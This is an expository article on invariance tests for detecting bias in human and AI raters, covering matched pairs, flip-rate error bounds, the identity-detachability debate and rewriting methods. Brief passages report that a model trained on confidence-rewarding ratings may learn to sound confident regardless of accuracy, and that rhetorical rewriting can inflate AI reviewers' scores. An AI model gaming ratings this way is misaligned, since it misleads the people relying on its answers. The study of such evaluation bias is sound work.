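# Invariance tests for rater bias: editing features that should not change a rating

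## What can an invariance test show when nobody knows the right answers?

An invariance test is a way to look for bias in ratings when nobody knows which ratings are correct. A tester takes an item, such as an answer, an essay or a manuscript, and changes one feature that should not affect its rating. The tester then compares the ratings that people or AI models give the two versions. Researchers use the same comparison to study hiring discrimination, by sending employers matching applications under different names. Much software testing also relies on it.

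Suppose a tester has two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. One reads "I'm not certain, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869." The other reads "The Suez Canal definitely opened in 1869." The two answers form a matched pair, meant to differ only in tone, which is the target feature of the edit. The tester shows each answer to a separate group of raters and asks whether the date is accurate. That question is the criterion, and the correct label is the rating an item deserves under that criterion, whether or not anyone knows it. Both answers give the same date, so they have the same correct label. If most raters accept the date in the confident answer and most reject it in the hesitant one, tone has affected the ratings, and the tester can establish this without looking up when the canal opened.

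The criterion needs careful wording. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They had planned to treat adding a hedge as a neutral edit, but dropped that plan because a hedge changes how strong a claim is, which was part of what the models were judging. A question about the date alone avoids this problem.

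Showing each version to a separate group is a sensible precaution, since a rater who sees both may notice what is being tested and make the two ratings match. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 participants a single AI-written explanation in hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") wording.

Ratings like these now shape AI systems. Developers record which of two answers raters prefer and use this preference data to train reward models to score new answers as the raters would. They also prompt language models to rate answers in place of people, and a model used this way is called an AI judge. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes human feedback as the de facto standard for evaluating large language models and increasingly a training objective, so a bias that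 most raters share can pass into what the models learn.

### Why agreement hides a shared bias

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority, which works well if they make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Independent mistakes are also visible, because raters who err for different reasons disagree with one another.

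Mistakes with a common cause behave differently. Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it as a large and historic city in the state (the capital is Harrisburg). Giving more weight to confident respondents does not correct the result, since people are often as sure of the wrong answer as of the right one. The example comes from *Hive Mind*, a Scientific American article on the work in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017).

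A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact condition under which the majority of a large group of raters will be wrong. Let S be whatever the raters have in common, such as a background assumption or a reaction to some cue in the item, and let p(S) be the chance that a single rater is right given S. As the number of raters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. A shared influence only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer if each rater's chance of being right stays above one half, but if it pushes that chance below one half, adding raters makes the majority more reliably wrong.

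Tone could bias most raters in the same direction, and majority voting can amplify that bias. Suppose 60% of raters would reject a false claim when it is worded hesitantly, but only 45% would when it is worded confidently. A panel of eleven gets the hesitant version right about 75% of the time and the confident version about 37% of the time. With 101 raters, the figures are 98% and 16%, so a modest effect on individuals nearly reverses the panel's verdict. Averaging over more raters tends to cancel rater-specific biases, which are each person's departures from the average shift, but it does not remove a shared bias like this one, which moves most raters in the same direction.

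Panels of AI judges suffer badly from common errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label items from three language-inference tasks and found that, scored as right or wrong against a reference label, the whole panel supplied only about two independent votes. *Odds Law* contains a formula that makes such a figure less surprising: n correlated voters concentrate their vote share like

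$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, where γ measures how strongly the votes move together. If γ is 0.5, no panel is ever worth more than two voters, however many members join it. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

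Both of these studies had reference answers to compare with. Without them, a tester is in the position that *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates with a shooting range. Someone who sees only the back of the target can tell whether a team's shots scatter, but not whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to one side of it. An invariance test is like having the team shoot at the same bull's-eye again after changing a condition that shouldn't matter. If the cluster moves, at least one of the two clusters is off the bull's-eye.

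### From flips to a minimum error rate

The hesitant and confident versions have the same correct label. If they received different labels, at least one of those labels is wrong, even though nobody knows the correct one. If raters can choose only "accurate" or "inaccurate", exactly one is wrong.

Now repeat this for N claims. The flip rate *f* is the share of matched pairs whose two versions receive different labels. There are *f*N flips, each containing at least one mistake, among 2N labels in all. Hence

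$$\text{average error rate over the two versions} \;\ge\; \frac{fN}{2N} = \frac{f}{2}.$$

With two possible labels the relation is exact once a further term goes in:

$$\text{average error rate} = \frac{f}{2} + s,$$

where *s* is the share of pairs in which both versions received the same wrong label. The tester can count *f* but has no access to *s*, which is why the result is a minimum and not an estimate.

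Suppose, then, that raters label 1,000 claims in both tones, with these invented results:

| | Confident version labelled "accurate" | Confident version labelled "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| **Hesitant version labelled "accurate"** | 510 | 40 |
| **Hesitant version labelled "inaccurate"** | 140 | 310 |

Confident wording changed the label on 140 claims from "inaccurate" to "accurate" and on 40 from "accurate" to "inaccurate", a total of 180 flips and a flip rate of 18%. The tester can therefore conclude, without checking any claims, that the 2,000 labels contain at least 180 mistakes, an average error rate of at least 9%.

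The share of claims labelled "accurate" rose from 55% to 65%. With "accurate" counted as 1 and "inaccurate" as 0, this rise of 10 percentage points is the average shift, which is the mean difference in rating between the two versions. The true share of accurate claims is the same for both versions, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong by 5 points or more.

The average shift is better evidence of bias than the number of flips, because inconsistency also causes flips. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that one AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts when given the same input again, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Such flips still count towards the minimum error rate, since one of two contradictory verdicts is wrong. But they aren't evidence that tone matters, and they should go in both directions about equally often. If tone had made no difference,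 about 90 of the 180 flips in the table would have gone each way.

The same reasoning applies to graded ratings, except that it uses how far apart the ratings are, not just whether they differ. If raters give one version 3 and the other 5 on a seven-point scale, the two errors add up to at least 2 points, whatever the correct rating is. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict probabilities from tables of data. When a model's predictions contradict one another, the size of the contradiction puts a lower bound on its error, again without needing labels.

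An invariance test can reveal errors even when nobody could have known *c*. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. No human can say how it should evaluate a difficult position, but even a beginner can see that rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning when there are no pawns or castling. Leela's evaluations of such equivalent boards were mostly close, though in rare cases its estimated chance of winning changed by as much as 69%. At least one of the two evaluations had to be badly wrong, and the testers could not tell which from the comparison alone.

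All of this assumes that the correct label, *c*, is the same for both versions. If the edit also makes an unintended change that alters the correct label, such as a new date, two different labels may both be right and the bound fails.

### What the comparison leaves open

A flip does not show which version raters got wrong. Suppose all 180 flipped claims in the table were true. Raters then wrongly rejected 140 of them in the hesitant version and only 40 in the confident one, so confident wording led to more accurate ratings. If all 180 were false, raters wrongly accepted 140 in the confident version and 40 in the hesitant one, so confident wording led to less accurate ratings. If the 140 claims accepted only in the confident version were true and the 40 accepted only in the hesitant version were false, all 180 mistakes were in the hesitant version. The table therefore does not show that raters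 trust confident answers too much, because they might equally trust hesitant answers too little. Settling the matter requires outside facts about the 180 flipped claims, but not about the rest of the thousand.

A more serious gap is that the test misses errors raters make equally on both versions. Someone who believes Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will probably accept the claim in either tone. Both labels are then wrong, but the pair does not flip, so the mistake goes into *s*.

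An invariance test can miss a large share of errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers. It varied the questions in up to ten ways, most of which should not change the correct answer, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of each model's answers from 0 to 1. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of 0.8 or higher, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Comparing the two models did not expose the problem either, because they shared 159 of these stable errors, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently. Low consistency was still a useful sign of error, since by the paper's counts about 34% of the low-consistency cases were wrong, compared with about 6% of the high-consistency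 ones. An invariance test therefore gives good evidence of a problem when an answer changes, but only weak evidence of accuracy when it doesn't.

A rater who calls everything accurate passes every invariance test. Exposing that rater requires a sensitivity test, in which the tester makes an edit that should change the correct label and checks whether the rating changes too. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven AI judges. Human annotators had confirmed how the edits affected the claims. With cut-offs set to make them at least 90% stable under neutral edits, the judges kept their verdict on about 95% of those edits on average. They changed it on only about 32% of the edits that should have changed it, which suggests that a low flip rate in judges like these is partly due to insensitivity.

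### Origins in software testing

Programmers had to test outputs without knowing the right answers well before anyone rated chatbots. Testing a program normally requires a test oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input whose output must stand in a known relation to the original output. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, which is hard to check when the network is large. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so two different answers expose a bug. They expected that a faulty program would "most likely" go wrong differently on the return trip, which concedes that this test, like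 an invariance test of raters, can miss an error that affects both outputs equally.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models with CheckList, a testing method and software tool inspired by metamorphic tests. Its invariance test applies an edit that preserves the label and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Its directional expectation test, the forerunner of the sensitivity test, applies an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Both tests work on unlabelled text. In tweets to airlines, swapping one place name for another should not change a tweet's sentiment, but it changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet more positive, but the same model failed that test 34.6% of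 the time.

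## Which features should not affect a rating?

Whether a feature should affect a rating depends on the criterion. A shop might reply to a customer with "Your refund will arrive on Friday" or "Your refund will arrive on Friday, so stop asking." Raters judging accuracy should rate these replies the same, since both give the same day, but raters judging politeness should rate the second one lower. The pair is an invariance test when the criterion is accuracy and a sensitivity test when it is politeness, so a tester has to choose the criterion before deciding which features are irrelevant.

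Forensic laboratories also have to decide what information their examiners should use. The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* defines information as task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw conclusions from the physical evidence at hand. A witness's account may help investigators decide what to collect at a crime scene, but it should not influence the comparison of two fingerprints. The kind of surface a print came from is relevant to that comparison because a curved surface can distort the print.

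### Evidence that is no part of the label

The Commission also considers a suspect's confession. The confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print at the scene, but the Commission classes it as irrelevant to the fingerprint examiner because it gives no information about how well the prints match.

A feature can therefore be irrelevant in two senses. It is definitionally irrelevant if changing it alone doesn't change the correct label, and evidentially irrelevant if knowing it doesn't help predict the correct label. An invariance test requires only definitional irrelevance, and many definitionally irrelevant features are still useful evidence.

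Length is one feature that should not affect a rating. SNLI and MultiNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to label whether one sentence follows from the other, which does not depend on the number of words. But Schoch and Ji (2025) recount in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that earlier researchers found length helps to predict the label in both collections. In another task, picking the right ending for a short story, always choosing the longer ending beats guessing.

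An author's name can work the same way. Suppose a reviewer has to judge whether a paper is sound. The reviewer believes that 60% of papers by famous authors are sound, and 30% of papers by unknown authors. This paper reads well, and the reviewer considers such a text twice as likely to come from a sound paper as from an unsound one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

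$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{name, text})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{name, text})}=\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{name})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsound})}.$$

The last factor is 2, so reading the paper doubles the odds that it is sound:

| | Famous author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being sound, before reading | 60% | 30% |
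| Odds before reading | 1.5 to 1 | 0.43 to 1 |
| Odds after reading | 3 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Chance of being sound, after reading | 75% | 46% |

If the reviewer recommends any paper that is more likely sound than not, the recommendation depends on the name. (A later section describes an experiment in which a Nobel laureate's name had such an effect on peer reviewers.) The text is the same, so one of the two recommendations must be wrong, and the minimum error rate from the previous section still applies. But the reviewer has not reasoned badly, because 75% and 46% are the right conclusions given the 60% and 30% figures.

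Those figures may themselves reflect prejudice. A reviewer who had only imagined the gap between famous and unknown authors would show the same shift of 29 percentage points, so an invariance test could not distinguish this reviewer from a well-informed one. Distinguishing them would require a record of how many papers from each group turned out to be sound.

### Whether raters should use such evidence

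The case for letting raters use authors' names is that it can reduce mistakes. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, half of them by unknown authors, and two thirds of sound papers read well but only one third of unsound ones do. A reviewer who ignores names and recommends whatever reads well judges about 667 papers correctly. A reviewer who also uses names judges about 683 correctly by rejecting every paper by an unknown author, since even those that read well have only a 46% chance of being sound. This reviewer rejects about 117 unsound papers that the first would have recommended, but also 100 sound ones.

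If the only aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, and nobody else will take the author's record into account, telling raters to ignore it makes their ratings less accurate. Similarly, a rater who has two minutes to judge an answer and no way to check it will be less accurate if they ignore its tone, provided that hesitant answers are wrong more often than confident ones.

Often, though, somebody else will take the record into account. Say an editor shares the reviewer's beliefs about famous and unknown authors, and mistakes the reviewer's 75% for a verdict on the text alone. For the famous author, the editor multiplies the odds based on the name, 1.5, by the reviewer's odds, 3, and gets 82%. For the unknown author, the same mistake gives 27%. Counting the name twice has widened the gap between the two authors from 29 points to 55. If the reviewer had reported only that the text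 doubles the odds, the editor could have counted the name once and reached 75% and 46%.

The Commission separates these roles for the same reason. Its formal definition covers information that helps an examiner judge how probable the physical evidence is under each hypothesis, which corresponds to the last factor in the formula above. A confession affects only the odds the examiner starts with, so the Commission leaves it to police, prosecutors and jurors. The author's name in the example also affects only the starting odds. The name would be task-relevant if it helped the reviewer interpret the text, for instance by showing that an odd-looking symbol is standard notation in the author's field.

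Evidence of this kind can also lose its value once people act on it. Confident wording is easy to produce, so if developers train a model on ratings that reward it, the model can learn to sound confident about everything, and its tone then no longer indicates whether it is right.

Letting an author's fame affect the rating also raises a question of fairness. In the example, an unknown author's paper reaches even odds only if its text is at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a sound paper as from an unsound one. A famous author's paper reaches even odds at a ratio of 0.67, so it can pass even if its text counts slightly against it. A journal that promises to judge papers on their content can't justify that difference by the few errors per thousand it prevents.

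### A formal definition

Machine-learning researchers have a precise name for what an invariance test checks. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write *X* for an item, *Z* for a feature that should not matter, and *X(z)* for the item as it would have been if *Z* had taken the value *z* and nothing else had intervened. A model *f* that predicts labels is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

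$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

If a rater replaces the model, *X(z)* and *X(z')* are a matched pair, and the equation requires the same rating for both. But the ratings should be the same only if the correct label *c* also satisfies *c(X(z)) = c(X(z'))*, which depends on the criterion. Veitch and colleagues leave this to the analyst. For example, whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it depends on what the prediction is for.

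Their account is most useful where a feature affects both parts of a text that matter to the criterion and parts that don't. Suppose the criterion is whether a product review is helpful and *Z* is the reviewer's enthusiasm. Some of the review, such as its topic, doesn't depend on enthusiasm. Enthusiasm also affects parts that don't help readers, such as exclamation marks. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer review with more detail, which does help readers. A rater who was fully invariant to enthusiasm would have to ignore everything it affects, including the detail. A sensible tester would therefore edit only the exclamation marks.

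The same paper helps explain why testers edit items instead of comparing existing ratings of, say, confident and hesitant answers. The pattern that an invariant model produces in existing data depends on whether the text determines the label or the label shapes the text. When the text determines the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the feature and label are linked only by a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of the feature. When the label shapes the text, as when a viewer's opinion of a film determines what the viewer writes, predictions need to be independent of the feature only among items with the same correct label. A tester who doesn't know the correct labels can't check that. Even a model that shows the right pattern may not be invariant. Editing the item avoids these problems,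 as long as the edit doesn't change the correct label.

### Length, hedges and dialect

Length is the most common mixed case in ratings of AI answers, since longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assumed that a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, reflects the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the judge finds an answer regardless of length, and includes qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is how much information the answer contains. They measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer's text is given the question.

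Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to judge answers and to write the reference answers, so their results describe an AI judge, not people. When they pasted three copies of an answer together, tripling its length without changing its information mass, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When they asked for more or less detail without otherwise constraining quality, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

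A preference for longer answers therefore doesn't by itself show a bias towards length, because the judge may be rewarding what the extra words contain. The pasted answers are weaker evidence that length has no effect of its own, because triple repetition is an obvious defect and smoother padding might have done better. Entropy also can't show whether a reader wanted the information. In one of the paper's examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people preferred a shorter one.

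Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length. This stops a model from winning by writing more, but it also gives a longer answer no credit for covering something the shorter one left out. Whether it deserves credit depends on the criterion. If raters are judging whether an answer contains a false statement, a tester can add a sentence that repeats an earlier point and expect the same rating. If they are judging which answer is more useful, the added sentence wastes the reader's time and may deserve a small penalty. Annotators have disagreed about this kind of padding, as a later section describes.

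Similarly, only some hedges leave the claim unchanged. The one in the Suez Canal answer doesn't change the date. But "This drug may prevent migraines" is a weaker claim than "This drug prevents migraines", and if the trials are inconclusive, the weaker claim can be accurate when the stronger one is not. Even a hedge that doesn't change the claim can carry information in ordinary life, because people tend to hedge when they are unsure. In an invariance test, the tester chooses the wording, so it isn't evidence of what any writer knew. Raters can't know that, and they may be reacting out of a habit that is useful elsewhere.

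Dialect is a harder case when the criterion is offensiveness, because some words are insults when outsiders use them but friendly forms of address between members of a group. If a post's dialect suggests that its author belongs to the group, it can change the meaning of such a word and therefore the correct label. A tester who rewrites the post in standard English but keeps the word may turn a greeting into a slur. Grammatical features such as "he late" for "he is late" are safer to edit, since they don't make a sentence more or less insulting. A post with a reclaimed word can still be used in a sensitivity test, where raters should find the dialect version less offensive and rating it more offensive is an error.

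### The objection that identity is not detachable

Testers who vary a name or a dialect usually want to measure the effect of something it signals, such as race or gender. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, a study in which researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Researchers call such experiments audit studies and commonly take them to show the effect of race with everything else held fixed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces this idea to a US court ruling that the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes in support of a causal theory of discrimination. The court's test is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the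 same."

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that changing an applicant's race can't leave everything else the same. She starts from the view that racial categories come from history and social practice, not from biology. If so, an applicant's race affects what the rest of the application means. Segregation and neglect have left Black and white neighbourhoods in most large US cities with schools of different average quality, so an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés and in identical skirts have not presented themselves identically, because a skirt means something different on a man. Whether turning the man away is discrimination depends on what people think workplaces may fairly expect, which an experiment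 can't settle.

The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann restate the objection in terms of causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Such models assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one cause without disturbing how the others work. The paper illustrates the problem with Catholicism. It is easy to find a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, but if the Pope's role is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of it, nobody can remove that role and then measure the effect of "being Catholic" on its own.

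Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using figures from the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women more often applied to the competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. A causal analyst can hold department fixed and look for any remaining effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst who holds it fixed has removed some of what makes sex discrimination a special concern. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that most social categories may not allow the kind of switch that counterfactual tests of fairness require.

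Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audit studies don't need to change anybody's race, because they change only a signal of it. Weinberger borrows an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Lending a commoner the cape and stick would show whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently, though not why the society has Royals. People do have to recognise the signal, so the résumé researchers surveyed people about names and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not see that way.

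This reply suits invariance tests because a tester edits a byline or a spelling, not a person. Weinberger accepts, however, that the objection succeeds in some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept, but not if we compare him with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. Nothing about the employee determines which comparison is right.

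Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply, comparing the relation between race and names, education and appearance to the relation between red and its shades, such as crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, an experimenter can say that redness causes the pecking, even though every red object is some particular shade. The claim is justified because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect. On this account, an experimenter can likewise attribute an effect to race if different ways of changing race produce similar results, even though nobody can change it while leaving all its constituents alone.

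Testers can therefore compare the effects of individual names. If a dozen names associated with the same group all shift ratings by a similar amount, it makes sense to speak of the group's effect, but if two of the names account for most of the shift, the tester has probably found a reaction to something else about those two. Mossé and colleagues claim only that their framework forces researchers to state their value judgements about which comparisons matter, not that it removes the need for them.

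The two sides partly agree. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies valuable, and says they are persuasive because people widely agree that applicants with the same credentials should be treated the same. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but object that researchers rarely defend the tests' assumptions about what race is and what treatment is fair. For example, if raters who see a Black-sounding name also assume that the author is poor, adding details to equalise apparent wealth removes part of what the name conveyed, while leaving them out may mean the test measures a reaction to class as well as race. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on which question the tester wants to answer.

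How much this matters for an invariance test depends on how much the criterion concerns the person. If raters are judging whether a mathematical proof is valid, the author's race can't change the correct label, on any account of what race is. If they are judging how promising a student is, the same exam result may indicate more promise in a student from a neglected school, so it isn't obvious that two students with identical marks should get identical ratings. A tester who treats identical ratings as the standard is taking a position on that question.

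### Settling the matter before a test

Testers can first check the written instructions to see which features should not affect a rating. If raters are asked "Is the date in this answer correct?", tone, length and authorship should not matter. Almost any feature could be relevant to "Which answer is better?", so a shift in ratings may show only that raters like the feature. When the instructions are vague, it is better to rewrite them than to guess how raters understood them.

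It also helps to imagine a rater with unlimited time. A reviewer who could check every step of a paper would have little use for the author's name, which is only a substitute for checking, but would still need to notice the word "may" in a claim about a drug, because it is part of the claim. This thought experiment helps less when the evidence can't be checked. If a paper rests on field notes that only the author has seen, even a reviewer with unlimited time has to consider whether the author is trustworthy.

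Testers can also show raters the results. Reviewers who learn that they scored the same text lower under an unknown name may say that the name should not have counted, which makes the shift a bias by their own standards. Or they may defend the lower score, perhaps because they trust some laboratories more than others, in which case the disagreement is about whether the name should count. Asking raters beforehand what influences them is no substitute, because irrelevant information can affect people who sincerely believe they are being objective, as the National Commission on Forensic Science notes.

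Raters may disagree about which features are relevant, and they are not always the right people to decide. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found no consensus among forensic analysts, and concluded that each discipline needs to decide what is relevant before laboratories can properly control what analysts see. For most ratings, the decision belongs to whoever will use the labels and answer for the consequences, such as a journal's editors or a model's developer. Ratings of offensiveness are an exception, because the people whose speech is being rated know better than a platform's managers what their words mean. Whoever decides should write the decision down before any ratings come in. Otherwise a tester who finds a large shift can declare the feature irrelevant afterwards and report a bias, and an organisation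 that dislikes the result can declare it relevant.

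## How is one feature changed while the rest stays fixed?

To test whether tone affects a rating when it shouldn't, a tester needs two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. But someone who rewrites "I'm not certain, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869" to sound confident may also make accidental, or off-target, changes, such as shortening it, tidying its grammar or adding the month.

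An off-target change is worse if it could change the correct label. Fixing a typo leaves that label unchanged, so the minimum error rate still holds, though the tester may blame tone for a rating change that the typo fix caused. Adding the month would change the correct label if the month were wrong.

### Why not compare existing answers?

If a tester skips the editing and subtracts the average rating of short answers in existing preference data from that of long ones, the difference combines the effect of length with the effects of everything that varies with it. Long answers also contain more information, tend to have more headings, and may come from better models.

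In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) distinguish a feature's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the feature. For the isolated effect, the rest of the text must have the same distribution with and without the feature. Assigning texts to raters at random prevents the long answers from going to the more generous raters, but it does not remove the differences between the texts themselves.

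Statistical adjustment can help, but a crude description of the rest of the text leaves out things that affect ratings. If the description is very detailed, hardly any long answer has a short counterpart that matches it, so the estimate depends on a few unusual texts. Editing avoids both problems because the tester creates the missing counterpart.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) showed in *RATE* how misleading the simple subtraction can be. They took a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should depend little on length, and ran it on a series of samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The apparent effect of length grew with each sample, although the program did not change. On leading reward models, the simple subtraction gave much larger effects of length than their own method, and they suggest that the models'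 reputation for favouring long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Five ways to make a pair

The least intrusive method leaves the item alone and changes what accompanies it. A tester can present the Suez answer as the work of a history professor or of a schoolchild. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) told AI judges that 90% of people preferred one of two answers, and in another test swapped the order of the answers. Both tests left the wording of the answers unchanged. They also put statements such as "I am a woman" at the start of an answer. When labels fail, it is usually because they convey more than the tester intended or look so out of place that raters guess the purpose. A professor's name may also suggest an age or a nationality, and a statement of gender looks odd before a comparison of two decimals. Labels also can't change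 a feature of the text itself, such as its length.

Rule-based edits change the text in a way the tester can specify completely. They are well suited to layout. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested AI judges with extra blank lines, spaces and indentation, which a few lines of code can add without changing the words. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), a study of automated essay scoring, used rules to insert errors into essays and disrupt their organisation, but used GPT-4 to correct, simplify or complicate the essays. Rules that damage a text are much easier to write than rules that improve it. Rules also don't account for context. Replacing "may" with "will" makes "The treaty may fail" more confident, but it turns the permission "You may leave now" into something like an order.

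In a small study in *CREST* (2023), annotators found human-written edits of film reviews and sentence pairs more valid and more natural than those of two automatic systems, although those systems were much weaker than today's language models. The main drawback of editing by hand is the labour. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, note that an earlier experiment on non-native-sounding English in peer review relied on manual edits and so covered only abstracts. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 complete papers. Human editors may also interpret the same instruction differently. Asked to make an answer "more confident", one might delete "I think" and another might add "definitely".

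Testers now usually have a language model rewrite the text, because this is flexible and cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. The model typically fails by changing more than the tester asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared three models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with the students' own revisions. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and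 deleted "perhaps". These edits reversed the student's reason and made the conclusion more confident, which would ruin a test of either accuracy or tone.

These models also had an expert's advice on improving each essay, which tends to lead to bigger changes than a tester's instructions would. But the direction of the changes matters as much as their size. The students' revisions moved the essays' meaning in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved it in a common one. Off-target changes that differ from item to item partly cancel in the average shift, but a change the model makes every time does not.

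Stricter instructions help keep the rest of a text fixed. Chen and colleagues told their rewriting model to make exactly one edit, add or remove no facts and keep the length nearly constant. With similar rules, 57–80% of the sentences that Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared were unchanged, depending on the type of rewrite. Models can still change the meaning, at least when people use them for ordinary polishing. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged about 82% of 282 rewritten claims consistent with the originals, and they often disagreed about which ones were not. The next section covers such checks, and a later one covers the problems of translating posts into a dialect by machine.

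Finally, a tester can ask a model for fresh text in different styles. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes generating several abstracts from the same research content, each in the voice of a different persona, such as a cautious or a visionary writer. Hosking and colleagues likewise used style instructions to obtain more or less assertive answers. This produces natural writing, but the content can change along with the style. A model told to be cautious may choose other facts, leave out a step or make a mistake that it would avoid if told to be confident. Supplying the content in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still decides what to include. Such comparisons can show that one style of answering receives higher ratings overall, but they are weak evidence that wording alone is responsible.

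### Separating the feature from the rewriting

If a model improves everything it rewrites, comparing an original with its rewrite will make almost any feature look beneficial. One remedy is to rewrite the original twice, once to strengthen the feature and once to weaken it. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 research papers. When the rewriting models emphasized a paper's contributions, AI reviewers' overall scores rose by 0.19 points on average. When the models instead blended the contributions into the narrative, scores still rose, by 0.05 points. Testing only the second version might have suggested that playing down contributions raises scores. The difference between the two versions, 0.14 points, is a better estimate of the effect of emphasis because both were rewritten by a model.

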